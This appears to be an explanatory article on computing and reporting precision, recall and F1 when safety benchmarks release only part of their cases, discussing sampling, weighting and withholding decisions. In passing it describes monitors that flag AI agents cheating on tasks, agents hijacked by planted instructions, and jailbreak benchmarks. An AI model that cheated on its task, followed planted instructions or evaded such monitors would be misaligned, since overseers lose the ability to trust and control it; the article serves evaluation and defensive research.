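# Reporting precision, recall and F1 when only part of a safety benchmark is public

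## Truncated benchmarks and the three measures

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test cases for measuring how an AI system deals with harm. A case may be a request for weapons instructions, or the record of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by using tools) cheating on its task. Publishers often release only some of the cases. For example, a repository may hold 100 cases while the published table gives results for 2,000. A reader can run a model on the 100, but the score will probably differ from the one in the table, which can't be recomputed from the repository.

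The *full set* is all of a benchmark's cases, public and private. The *public sample* is the part anyone can read, and the *withheld set* is the rest. A *truncated benchmark* is one whose publisher releases only a public sample but reports results for more than that sample.

Publishers withhold cases for reasons that include the danger of the text itself and the risk that models will train on it. The share they release varies. SecBench's developers report 47,910 cybersecurity questions, of which *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) found 3,000 public. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, collected 10,919 transcripts of agents at work for its MALT dataset and published 7,179 of them.

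### Testing a model and testing a classifier

Some safety benchmarks, such as AILuminate, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, test how a model behaves. AILuminate's testers send a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, define the score as the number of unsafe responses divided by the total number of responses. This is a violation rate, so lower is better.

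Other benchmarks test a classifier, a system that flags some cases and lets the rest pass. The classifier may be a guardrail model that screens prompts and answers, a monitor that reads an agent's transcript, or a judge that grades another model's output. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 guardrail models on prompts, reasoning traces and final responses already labeled safe or unsafe, and compared the models' classifications with the labels. The important results are how many unsafe items a guardrail caught and how many safe ones it blocked by mistake. These are usually reported with precision, recall and F1, since a violation rate would make no sense here.

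The same model can do well on a test of its own behaviour and badly on a test of its judgement. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on two benchmarks. In AgentHarm, the model acts and may carry out a harmful task. In R-Judge, it reads stored transcripts and says which are unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 but recognised only 4% of the harmless R-Judge transcripts as harmless. A reader can learn little from a table headed "safety score" without knowing which kind of test produced it.

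Precision and recall are also relevant to violation rates when a classifier decides which of a chatbot's answers count as violations. AILuminate uses an ensemble of language models for this. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the ensemble to let few unsafe answers through, which also produces many false alarms, so it probably counts more violations than there are. They regard the ensemble's errors as the largest source of uncertainty in their scores. From here on, though, the main subject is testing classifiers.

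### The four counts

An invented benchmark will make the definitions concrete, and the later sections reuse its counts. It has 2,000 cases. Of these, 400 are *positive*, meaning that a classifier ought to flag them (a harmful prompt, a transcript with cheating in it), and 1,600 are negative. "Positive" carries no praise here, as in a positive medical test. A classifier has gone through all 2,000 cases with these results:

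| | Positive cases | Negative cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 true positives (TP) | 160 false positives (FP) | 480 |
| Not flagged | 80 false negatives (FN) | 1,440 true negatives (TN) | 1,520 |
| Total | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |

Statisticians call such a table a confusion matrix. A true positive is a harmful case that the classifier caught, and a false negative is one that it missed. A false positive is a false alarm on a harmless case. A true negative is a harmless case that it rightly let pass. Four quantities follow from the counts:

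- Prevalence is the share of positive cases in the set: 400 / 2,000 = 20%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: TP / (TP + FP) = 320 / 480 = 0.667.
- Recall is the share of positive cases that the classifier flagged: TP / (TP + FN) = 320 / 400 = 0.800.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 640 / 880 = 0.727.

F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall because it stays close to the smaller of the two. On this benchmark, a classifier that flags every case has a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.2. The ordinary average of these is 0.6, while F1 is 0.333.

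If a classifier flags nothing, its precision is undefined, because there are no flagged cases to divide by, and must be set by convention. The evaluator in *RePolicy* (2026), a paper on safeguards for agents, assigns zero whenever a denominator is zero. This is sensible as long as the publisher states the rule.

The counts also show how a classifier distorts a violation rate. If the 2,000 cases were a chatbot's answers and the classifier evaluated them, it would flag 480 as violations, a rate of 24%, when the true rate is 20%.

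### What F1 leaves out

Precision and recall measure different kinds of error, and F1 combines them into one number. A second invented classifier catches only 240 of the 400 positive cases but raises just 20 false alarms. It has a precision of 0.923, a recall of 0.600 and an F1 of 480 / 660, again 0.727. The two classifiers have the same F1, although the second misses 160 harmful cases compared with the first one's 80. F1 doesn't show which is preferable, because that depends on whether people have time to look through false alarms and on how much damage a missed case does.

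The same thing happens with real monitors. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, in which a monitor must point out the cheating commands in an agent's transcript. Four models landed between 50.90 and 52.99 on F1 (here on a scale of 100) with different balances of precision and recall. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the second-highest recall in the test, 68.55, but a precision of only 54.84, because it flagged too much. (A reader who puts those two numbers into the F1 formula gets about 61. The published figures are averages over 169 transcripts, and an average of F1 scores is generally lower than the F1 of the averages.)

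True negatives do not enter F1. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, write the score using only the "relevant" cases, those that are positive or that the classifier flagged. In the invented benchmark, that is 560 cases out of 2,000. If the publisher added 10,000 easy harmless cases and the classifier flagged none of them, accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are right) would rise from 0.88 to 0.98, but F1 would stay at 0.727. This is often an advantage, since nobody can raise F1 by padding the benchmark with easy harmless cases. However, F1 alone is a poor measure of how well a classifier recognises harmless material.

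Wang and colleagues found that this matters for R-Judge, which uses F1 as its headline figure and has 571 transcripts, 52.7% of them unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time gives an F1 of 0.690 there. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could to some degree tell safe transcripts from unsafe ones. The F1 from always answering "unsafe" is 2π / (1 + π), where π is the prevalence, so on the invented benchmark it is only 0.333. An F1 of 0.70 would therefore be a poor result on R-Judge but a fairly good one on the invented benchmark, so readers need to know the prevalence to interpret the score.

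### Why precision moves with prevalence

Recall depends only on the positive cases, so it doesn't change if a publisher doubles the number of harmless cases and changes nothing else. Precision falls, because more harmless cases produce more false alarms, which are counted in its denominator.

The invented classifier has a recall of 0.800 and a false-positive rate of 0.100, since it flags 160 of the 1,600 negative cases. With those two rates fixed, precision at any prevalence π follows from

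precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

For a set of 2,000 cases the formula gives:

| Prevalence | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800 | 200 | 100 | 900 | 0.889 | 0.800 | 0.842 |
| 20% | 320 | 80 | 160 | 1,440 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.727 |
| 2% | 32 | 8 | 196 | 1,764 | 0.140 | 0.800 | 0.239 |

The classifier is the same in every row, but as prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) falls from eight or nine in ten to about one in seven. F1 falls with it.

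Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, show that a real detector can rank sessions fairly well and still have low precision when attacks are rare. A hijacked agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in, say, a web page or an e-mail. One of their detectors scored a hijacked session higher than a harmless one in about 88% of random pairs. But when 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

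Their experiment also exposes a weakness in the formula, which assumes that the harmless cases in both settings are of the same kind and differ only in number. When Abbasi and colleagues varied the share of hard negatives, harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks, precision at the same 2% ranged from 0.039 to 0.117. Recall also depends on the kind of positive cases, though not on their number, so a set full of crude attacks will give a higher recall than a set of subtle ones. Still, a publisher who states recall and the false-positive rate lets readers calculate precision for a prevalence of their own. Some papers now do that calculation for them. For example, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors, uses the same formula to report precision at a chosen base rate.

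### Three questions about a published figure

Suppose that the invented benchmark is truncated. Its publisher releases 100 cases, withholds 1,900 and reports an F1 of 0.727. Doubts about that number tend to run together, but they come down to three separate questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others:

- Is the figure correct for the full set?
- Does the public sample resemble the full set?
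- Does the full set resemble real use?

For the full-set scores to be correct, the labels have to be right, the classifier has to have run on every case, and the four counts have to add up to 2,000. Even the number of cases behind a score can be unclear. SecBench has 47,910 reported questions and 3,000 released ones. Berriche and colleagues scored only the 661 released questions in English, so a reader could take a SecBench score to cover any of the three numbers. METR's monitor results also cover only part of MALT. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 transcripts by hand and assumed that the other 8,229 were benign, with an expected error of 6%, or roughly 490 wrong labels. METR carefully limits its monitor results to the reviewed transcripts and says so, but a reader who sees "10,919 transcripts" and then a detection rate could easily assume that the rate covers all of them.

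Whether the public sample resembles the full set depends on how the publisher chose it. A random 100 cases from the invented benchmark would contain about 20 positive ones. If the publisher instead picked 50 of each kind, a reader who ran the classifier on the sample should get a precision of about 0.889 and might conclude that the reported 0.667 was wrong, although both figures are right. METR released the transcripts of tasks that were already public, 169 out of 403, rather than a random sample, so results on the public part may well differ from results on the whole. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's tests of whether a monitor can read misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, leaving out some that rely on private or restricted data. They plot GPT-5.4's results on the open part separately, and the model's system card (the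 safety document that accompanies it) has the results for the full suite, which makes any gap between the two easier to see.

Even if the publisher released every case, the full set might not resemble real use. Benchmark builders collect harmful cases on purpose, because two in a thousand would be too few to measure recall. In TRACE, 57% of the prompts are unsafe. Abbasi and colleagues found that in eleven evaluations of agent detectors, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that included both classes, while successful hijacks in actual service are likely to be rare. METR warns that the frequency of its labels doesn't meaningfully measure how often agents misbehave. The cases can also differ in kind from those in real use. Contractors wrote AILuminate's prompts for the benchmark, and none are recordings of real users.

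Outside data can narrow this gap somewhat. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies a model's non-refusal rate in each harm category by the category's share in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Sexual content and violent extremism had similar refusal rates on the benchmark, but after the correction, the estimated frequency of sexual content was about ten times that of violent extremism because users ask for it far more often.

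## Deciding what to release and what to withhold

The publisher of the invented benchmark releases 100 cases and keeps 1,900 private, so readers can't recompute the F1 of 0.727. This is a real drawback, and the publisher needs a reason to withhold the cases. The usual reasons are that the text could help someone do harm, that developers could train on it, that the publisher has no right to release it, or that it could distress readers. These problems have different remedies, and not all of them require withholding.

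### Reasons for withholding cases

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards, and a tested collection of jailbreaks would be useful to an attacker. MLCommons, which runs a jailbreak benchmark alongside AILuminate, kept the attack strings private for version 0.5 to avoid enabling malicious use. An attacker could find the techniques elsewhere, which weakens the case for withholding them, because MLCommons invents none of its own and takes them from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. But *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports trying each attack in a range of configurations and keeping the ones with the highest success rates. A list of the settings that work best would save an attacker a lot of time.

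Some publishers accept this risk. In July 2026 the mobile industry body GSMA and the data-science platform Zindi published 4,216 adversarial tests in eight African languages. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, developers need such tests because safeguards that work in English routinely fail in languages with less training data. The release has public cases but no results for any model, the reverse of a truncated benchmark.

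Contamination is a concern for every kind of benchmark. It occurs when a model sees test cases or answers, either in training or by looking them up during the test, and its score rises without its ability improving. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an early sign of it from the programming site Codeforces, where GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems and none of ten recent ones. BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks, gives 26 AI benchmarks a median score of 5 out of 100 for longevity, according to MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026). MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but several of BenchRisk's authors, including Sean McGregor, also work on MLCommons benchmarks.

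Publishers should say which of these two reasons applies, because it isn't always obvious. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI's Max Fenkell says the company holds back DualChem data because models must never have seen the test. Without that explanation, a reader might assume that Scale wanted to prevent misuse, since the benchmark has 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The reason affects how long the data must stay secret. A publisher who fears only contamination can release the old questions once a new version replaces them, but dangerous instructions will probably still be dangerous then.

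Privacy and licences can restrict what a publisher releases even when release would do no other harm, as with the tests that OpenAI left out of its monitorability release. A publisher can avoid part of this problem by settling the rights before collecting data. Ghosh and colleagues report that MLCommons required ownership of every prompt its suppliers delivered and reserved the right to release the prompts under a public licence.

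Some cases are also distressing to read, such as AILuminate's prompts about child sexual exploitation. Publishers can often deal with this by warning readers. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, tested 24 models on five safety benchmarks and put a content warning on the transcripts. A warning is enough when the only risk is to a reader who can stop reading. A warning helps annotators less, because their job is to read the cases, but withholding the cases from the public wouldn't protect annotators either.

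### AILuminate's tiers

AILuminate has several levels of access. MLCommons' *Technical Users* page lists four ways to run the benchmark:

| Test | Prompts | Prompt licence | Evaluator | Results publishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | CC-BY 4.0 (open) | Open source, such as Llama Guard | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | MLCommons AILuminate | Open source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons AILuminate | MLCommons' private evaluator | No |
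| Official | 12,000 | Confidential | MLCommons' private evaluator | Yes |

Both practice tests use the same 12,000 prompts, so the total is 24,000 for each language. The numbers seem unchanged. Maple and colleagues (2026) still describe more than 24,000 prompts per language, divided between a practice set and a private official set, and an undated MLCommons overview page gives the same numbers.

MLCommons refers to 12,000 "public practice prompts" in its overview and on its *Technical Users* page. But when it released the demo prompts, it wrote that the full practice set was available on request, and Ghosh and colleagues write the same in the benchmark's paper. These statements are consistent if "public" means only "not secret". Anyone may ask for the practice prompts, but people can download only 1,200 of them without asking. The public sample in the sense used here is therefore 1,200 prompts,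 or 5% of the total.

The pages also give different sources for the demo prompts. *Technical Users* describes them as a random tenth of the official test, which would mean that part of the confidential set is public. The paper, the release announcement and the FAQ (MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*) all place them in the practice set, and the FAQ states that this set shares no prompts with the official one. The *Technical Users* description is almost certainly wrong.

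An official grade therefore covers none of the public prompts. It should still indicate how a system would perform on them, because Ghosh and colleagues drew both sets at random from one pool, and MLCommons expects a system to score similarly on each. A reader could test that expectation by running a system on the public prompts with an open evaluator, though any gap from the official grade might come from the evaluator rather than the prompts.

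MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing any demo or practice result. Companies may use these results internally if they label them unofficial. Anyone who quotes an official top-level grade must give the language, the benchmark's full name and version, the system, and the date of retrieval.

The ban on publishing results from the public prompts has a sensible motive, because a developer could train on those prompts and then advertise the score. But it also stops a critic from reporting that a system with a good official grade does badly on them. A publisher who wants the public sample to serve as a check should let people publish results on it, provided they name the set they used.

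### A separate decision for each artifact

The cases are only one part of a benchmark, and a reason for withholding them may not apply to the rest. Maple and colleagues, for example, list what they released and what they withheld from the Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, which MLCommons published in 2026. The benchmark uses 264 prompts from AILuminate's practice set, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories. Eight open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) receive each prompt first as written and then disguised by jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, and MLCommons calls the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the Resilience Gap.

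| Artifact | AILuminate official test | Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Confidential | Attack prompts and names of the attacks withheld |
| Human labels | Evaluator's training data withheld | Kept for authorised reviewers |
| Scoring rubric | Public | Public |
| Judge models and prompts | Withheld | Kept for authorised reviewers |
| Judge's decision thresholds | Withheld with the evaluator | Kept for authorised reviewers |
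| Code | Test software open source | Attack code withheld |
| Per-case outputs | Withheld, even from the system's developer | Kept for authorised reviewers |
| Aggregate results | Overall and hazard grades for each system | Overall grade and Resilience Gap for each system; hazard and attack-category results pooled across systems |

Both benchmarks publish their rubrics, and a classifier benchmark should too. Without the rubric, readers can't tell what "positive" means, so they can't interpret recall. In the jailbreak benchmark's rubric, a judge scores each response from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and on whether it gives usable help. For most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. Training a model to satisfy that rule mostly trains it to behave well, so there is less reason to withhold the rubric.

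Ghosh and colleagues keep the prompts and component models of AILuminate's judge confidential because a developer could otherwise put the same judge in front of a chatbot as a filter and get a perfect score, even if the chatbot wasn't perfectly safe. This is a fair reason for benchmarks that use a model to grade open-ended answers. If people have labelled the cases in advance, as in the invented benchmark, there may be no judge to keep confidential.

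When the system being tested is a classifier, it often gives each case a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more positive cases but also raises more false alarms, so precision and recall mean little unless readers know the threshold. It is a setting of the classifier, not part of the test, and the publisher should state it or say that the classifier used its default.

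Labels for the public sample should come with the cases, since nobody can compute precision without them. Labels for the withheld set should stay private, because a developer who kept the prompts from an earlier test could train on them together with the labels. A script that counts errors and calculates F1 is harmless to release, but one that turns plain requests into working jailbreaks should be withheld.

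Per-case outputs need the most care in a chatbot test, because a jailbroken model's answer can be more dangerous than the prompt that produced it. But a classifier's output is usually "flagged" or "not flagged", so the publisher of the invented benchmark could release all 2,000 verdicts under random case numbers without revealing any text. The verdicts would be of little use without the labels, however.

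### The worst realistic harm

Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged each item by its worst realistic harm rather than the harm they expected. For each hazard category, they considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be and whether the content has a lawful use. They also asked whether attackers mainly lack information or materials, and how sophisticated the likely attackers are.

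The level of detail planned for publication differs between two of the gravest categories. With indiscriminate weapons, such as nerve gas or anthrax, a lack of specialised knowledge is a large part of what stops attackers, so Maple and colleagues expect to continue publishing nothing more detailed than results pooled across all systems. For child sexual exploitation, the only category whose content has no lawful purpose, MLCommons anticipates publishing results for each system in future releases. Child-safety experts advised that these would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse.

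MLCommons adopted a member organisation's suggestion to publish category results for individual systems only with margins of error. Version 1.0 can't meet this condition, so MLCommons withholds those results for every category, including the less sensitive ones. One reason is that each system received only 24 undisguised prompts per category, so a single response changes its baseline rate by about 4 percentage points. Even pooled over eight systems, the 1.56% baseline for violent crimes represents just 3 unsafe responses out of 192.

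The other reason is the judge, which passed 16.4% of the responses that people had labelled as violating and flagged 37.9% of those they had labelled as harmless. It also gives only a yes or no, without a confidence score, so any margin of error MLCommons could calculate now would cover sampling error but not the judge's mistakes.

The policy is reasonable but not entirely consistent, since the same judge produces the overall results that MLCommons does publish for each system. Maple and colleagues defend the grades by arguing that each system is compared with a fixed reference, which cancels out part of the error common to all systems. They concede that the judge's errors may differ between systems and so may not cancel out.

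MLCommons was right to publish the judge's error rates, because they let readers spot a problem without seeing the attack prompts. A judge that flags 37.9% of harmless responses and 83.6% of violating ones will flag at least 37.9% of any set, even one with no violations. Yet the benchmark's overall rate under attack is 18.65%, so the error rates can't hold for its responses as a whole, perhaps because the labelled responses were harder to judge.

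### Private content with public design

Truong and colleagues propose, as a general rule, keeping a benchmark's *content* private and publishing its *design*. The content consists of the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key, and the method of combining scores. The design consists of what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. They base this on the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps the live questions secret but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

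Truong and colleagues base their argument for secrecy on economic theory, treating benchmarking as a game in which the benchmark's creator moves first and a developer then adapts a model to the benchmark. A developer who can see the test may find it easier to fit the model to those questions than to improve it. If the questions are hidden, or the developer doesn't know how much each part counts, focusing on a few items becomes riskier, so it makes more sense to spread the effort. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends on their assumptions, including whether developers respond to a visible test by gaming it or by improving their models.

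The comparison with the SAT is imperfect, as they point out. Students forget most of the questions, but a company that runs a model on its own servers receives the full text of each prompt and may log it. Keeping the questions secret therefore requires controlling how models are tested as well as what is published. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a programme that does this outside safety, in which the US standards agency NIST tests models on blind data in a sequestered environment.

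The proposed line between content and design is in the wrong place for precision, recall and F1. If the method of combining scores stays private, readers won't know whether an F1 was calculated from total counts across all categories or by averaging category scores, and the two results can differ widely. Truong and colleagues are unclear on this point, since they also list scoring criteria among the things a publisher should disclose. Readers need the formula to interpret an F1 score, and knowing it helps a developer little. The scoring formula should therefore be public, while the questions and answer key can stay private.

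### The case for open benchmarks

The main argument for releasing everything is that other people can repeat the test. Maple and colleagues note that JailbreakBench, an academic benchmark, requires submitters to make their attack prompts public for this reason. By contrast, Kaiyom and colleagues report that the wider research community couldn't corroborate the UK AI Safety Institute's published results for five unnamed language models, or outside evaluators' pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

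Publishing the cases also lets outsiders find wrong labels. Myers, in *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, reports on researchers who look for flaws in AI benchmarks to fix them. Suppose that 20 of the 160 false positives in the invented benchmark are really harmful prompts that an annotator marked as harmless. The classifier was right about them, so true positives rise to 340 and false positives fall to 140. Precision rises from 0.667 to 0.708, recall from 0.800 to 0.810, and F1 from 0.727 to 0.756. With access to all 2,000 cases, an outsider could find the 20 errors by checking the 160 false positives. A random public sample of 100 cases would contain about eight of those false positives and, on average, one of the errors. The sample might make an outsider suspect labeling errors, but it would be poor evidence of how many there are.

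Finally, users of an open benchmark can check its results without relying on its owner. Truong and colleagues warn that companies that score models on their own private benchmarks and also sell access or consulting might shape the tests to suit their clients. MLCommons, which owns AILuminate, is a non-profit with many members. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because employees of AI companies help to develop the benchmark. A developer whose system gets a poor official grade doesn't receive a list of the prompts it failed. MLCommons offers to investigate large gaps between practice and official grades, but the developer still depends on MLCommons for an explanation.

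Openness is the better default for a research benchmark whose cases are fairly harmless and which will soon be out of date. Contamination does more harm to a benchmark that buyers or regulators will rely on for years, so its publisher has good reason to keep most of its cases private. The publisher then owes readers another way to check the results, such as controlled access. Google DeepMind (2026), for instance, is working with MLCommons and others to test a Gemini model on confidential benchmarks in a privacy-preserving environment.

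### Reasons that extend to the statistics

Few of the reasons for withholding cases apply to the totals. The invented benchmark's four counts contain no dangerous instructions or personal data, aren't useful for training a model, and won't distress a reader. A publisher who keeps 1,900 cases private for any of these four reasons can still publish all four counts, and usually the counts for each category.

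The clearest exception is a breakdown that would show attackers which model to target and how. A table showing which model is weakest on biological weapons, and against which kind of jailbreak, could be dangerous even if it contained no prompts. The danger is greater for open-weight models, because their developers can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Pooling the results across systems, as MLCommons does for weapons, removes most of this danger and still shows how the category compares with others. A publisher should pool only the dangerous breakdown and still report each system's overall results.

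Privacy can justify suppressing a very small category, such as one with two transcripts from one identifiable person. A licence can occasionally block a result too. Under MLCommons' policy, the providers of the eight open-weight models could decline publication only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

Poor accuracy is a reason to withhold a statistic even when the cases are harmless, but a publisher could easily abuse it by calling embarrassing figures too uncertain. MLCommons at least applied its condition to all categories and all systems. It is safer to set the minimum number of cases before seeing any results, and to publish the raw counts for categories that fall short so that readers can see how little evidence there is.

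## Drawing the public sample

The choice of which 100 of the invented benchmark's 2,000 cases to release determines how much outsiders can learn about the other 1,900. Each case's *inclusion probability*, the chance that the draw would put it into the public sample, matters most. Readers can estimate full-set results from the sample if they know these probabilities, but otherwise they can treat the public cases only as examples.

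Publishers use four kinds of sample:

| Sample | How the publisher gets 100 cases | Inclusion probability | What a reader may infer about the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Draws from all 2,000 at once | 5% for every case | Prevalence, precision, recall and F1, with margins of error |
| Stratified | Draws a fixed number from each label or category | Known, but may differ between groups | Precision, recall and F1, after weighting if the probabilities differ |
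| Hand-picked | Chooses cases that illustrate the benchmark | Unknown | What cases and labels look like, but no rates |
| Never scored | Takes cases from outside the full set | Zero for every scored case | What cases look like; rates only if both sets come from one random draw |

### Simple random samples

In a simple random sample, every group of 100 cases has the same chance of selection. The expected counts are a twentieth of those for the full set: 16 true positives, 4 false negatives, 8 false positives and 72 true negatives. These give a precision of 0.667, a recall of 0.800 and an F1 of 0.727, the same as for the full set, so a reader can calculate them from the sample without correction.

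The counts in a real draw will differ from these. The number of positive cases will usually fall between 12 and 28, and with so few, the margin of error on recall is wide. Scores on large samples vary too. In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents use software tools and randomly split their 1,000 tasks into 500 public and 500 private ones. The best model, Muse Spark, passed 82.2% of all the tasks. A model at that level could easily score two or three points higher on one half than on the other by chance.

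Simple random sampling also tends to miss small categories. If a category has only ten cases, a 5% sample will contain none of them about 60% of the time. A publisher who wants readers to see every category has to draw from each one separately.

### Stratified samples and the 50/50 distortion

To stratify a sample, the publisher divides the full set into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each. The strata might be the two labels, the hazard categories or combinations of them. If the publisher draws the same share from every stratum, here 20 positive and 80 negative cases, the sample matches the full set's prevalence exactly and readers can use its figures without adjustment.

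Many publishers would rather release equal numbers of both labels, since 20 positive cases give a poor picture of what a classifier misses. Suppose that the publisher draws 50 positive and 50 negative cases. The classifier still catches 80% of the positive cases and raises false alarms on 10% of the negative ones, so the expected results are:

| Set | Prevalence | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
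|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public sample (100) | 50% | 40 | 10 | 5 | 45 | 0.889 | 0.800 | 0.842 |
| Withheld set (1,900) | 18.4% | 280 | 70 | 155 | 1,395 | 0.644 | 0.800 | 0.713 |
| Full set (2,000) | 20% | 320 | 80 | 160 | 1,440 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.727 |

All three F1 scores are correct, and they differ only because precision changes with prevalence. The withheld set lost 12.5% of its positive cases but only about 3% of its negative ones, so its prevalence fell to 18.4% and its F1 to 0.713.

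The gap between the scores of 0.842 and 0.713 comes entirely from the draw, though a reader who saw only those scores might suspect that the classifier had trained on the public cases. The table also shows why a publisher shouldn't report the score on the withheld set as the score on the full benchmark. The error is small here but grows with the size of the public sample. If the publisher released 200 cases of each label, F1 on the remaining 1,600 would be 0.640.

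### Weighting the sample back to the full set

Readers can undo the distortion if they know the inclusion probabilities. Each sampled case stands for a number of cases in the full set, equal to one divided by its inclusion probability. Writing pᵢ for the inclusion probability of case i, the estimated number of true positives in the full set is

estimated TP = Σ 1/pᵢ, summed over the sampled cases that are true positives

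and the other three counts follow in the same way. This is inverse-probability weighting, which survey statisticians know as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. In the 50/50 sample, a positive case had a probability of 50/400 = 0.125 and so a weight of 8. A negative case had a probability of 50/1,600 = 0.03125 and a weight of 32.

| Count | In the sample | Weight | Estimate for the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
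| True positives | 40 | 8 | 320 |
| False negatives | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| False positives | 5 | 32 | 160 |
| True negatives | 45 | 32 | 1,440 |

The estimates match the full-set counts, so precision is again 0.667 and F1 is 0.727. The reader has to weight the counts before computing precision and F1, because no single factor converts an unweighted F1 of 0.842 into the correct value.

When the sample is stratified only by label, the reader can calculate precision without the weights by putting the sample's recall and false-positive rate into the earlier formula, together with the full set's prevalence of 20%. The reader needs the weights if the publisher has also drawn different shares from different categories.

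Weighting removes the distortion on average, but it magnifies chance variation in the sample. One more false positive in the sample, 6 instead of 5, raises the estimate for the full set from 160 to 192 and lowers F1 to 0.702, while one fewer raises F1 to 0.755. The 50/50 sample gives a steadier estimate of recall than a simple random sample because it has 50 positive cases rather than about 20, but it is worse for estimating the number of false positives.

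Weighting also can't correct for cases that had no chance of selection. This is a common problem in safety work, where the publisher may exclude the most dangerous cases before drawing the sample. Suppose that 80 of the 400 positive cases are too dangerous to publish, and that the classifier catches only 40 of them but 280 of the other 320. Even a perfectly representative sample of those 320 would suggest a recall of 0.875, when the true figure is 0.800. The publisher should state how many cases were ineligible and report the classifier's results on the eligible ones separately, so that readers can compare the sample with the part of the benchmark it represents.

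### When unequal draws do no harm

Whether unequal sampling probabilities distort a score depends on how the publisher computes it. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) divides 1,670 questions on Thai law into three parts: a private test split of 500, a public validation split of 498 and a reserve of 672 to replace the test split if it leaks. The test split has 29 or 30 questions from each of 17 legal domains, although the domains differ greatly in size. It therefore contains more than half of the 56 questions on securities and finance, but about a fifth of the 146 on family and succession.

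Akarajaradwong and colleagues average the scores within each domain and then give every domain equal weight, on both the full benchmark and the splits. The unequal draw therefore needs no correction, whereas a pooled score from such a split would give securities law far too much influence. Within each domain, they kept the proportions of questions whose underlying law is unchanged, amended or repealed, because these questions differ in how hard they are for models.

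They checked the result by running 13 models on every question. On a scale from 0 to 10, each model's score on the test split was within 0.07 points of its score on the full benchmark. (Two pairs of scores in their table are 0.08 apart, which rounding could explain.) This makes the agreement look slightly closer than it is, since the 500 test questions are also part of the full benchmark. The test and validation splits share no questions, and scores on them differed by 0.05 points on average and 0.16 at most. That is still close enough to be good evidence that running one of these models on the public questions will give roughly its private score.

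Stratifying on too many features is impractical. In *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, Küpers (2026) plans a 600-item translation test for two Namibian languages and stratifies by 11 linguistic phenomena, three sentence lengths and five domains. These make 165 combinations with an average of fewer than four items each, which is too few to put exactly 30% of each combination into a split. Küpers sensibly promises only that each group will keep roughly its proportion. For precision and recall, the label is the most important feature to stratify on, followed by the categories for which the publisher reports separate results.

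### Hand-picked examples

Publishers often choose public cases that explain the benchmark well. These cases can show readers how long the prompts are, what the labels mean and how the publisher treats borderline material. They can also disprove a general claim, since one French prompt shows that a benchmark isn't all in English. But clear examples are usually easy to classify, and a classifier that gets all of them right may do much worse on the rest. Weighting can't fix this, because nobody knows how likely the publisher was to pick each case.

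If a publisher doesn't say how it chose the public questions, readers should treat them as hand-picked. This applies to *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), which tests models' knowledge of Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Of its 142 questions, 30 are public and 112 are held out. Epstein gives the number of public questions in each domain but doesn't say how he selected them.

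Across 28 models, pooled accuracy was 68.3% on the public questions and 72.0% on the held-out ones. Epstein concludes that the public questions are not easier for the models, and says the comparison does not test for contamination. He would need a canary string (a unique marker placed in the public file so that later copies can be traced) or a published hash (a fingerprint) of the held-out questions to test for that.

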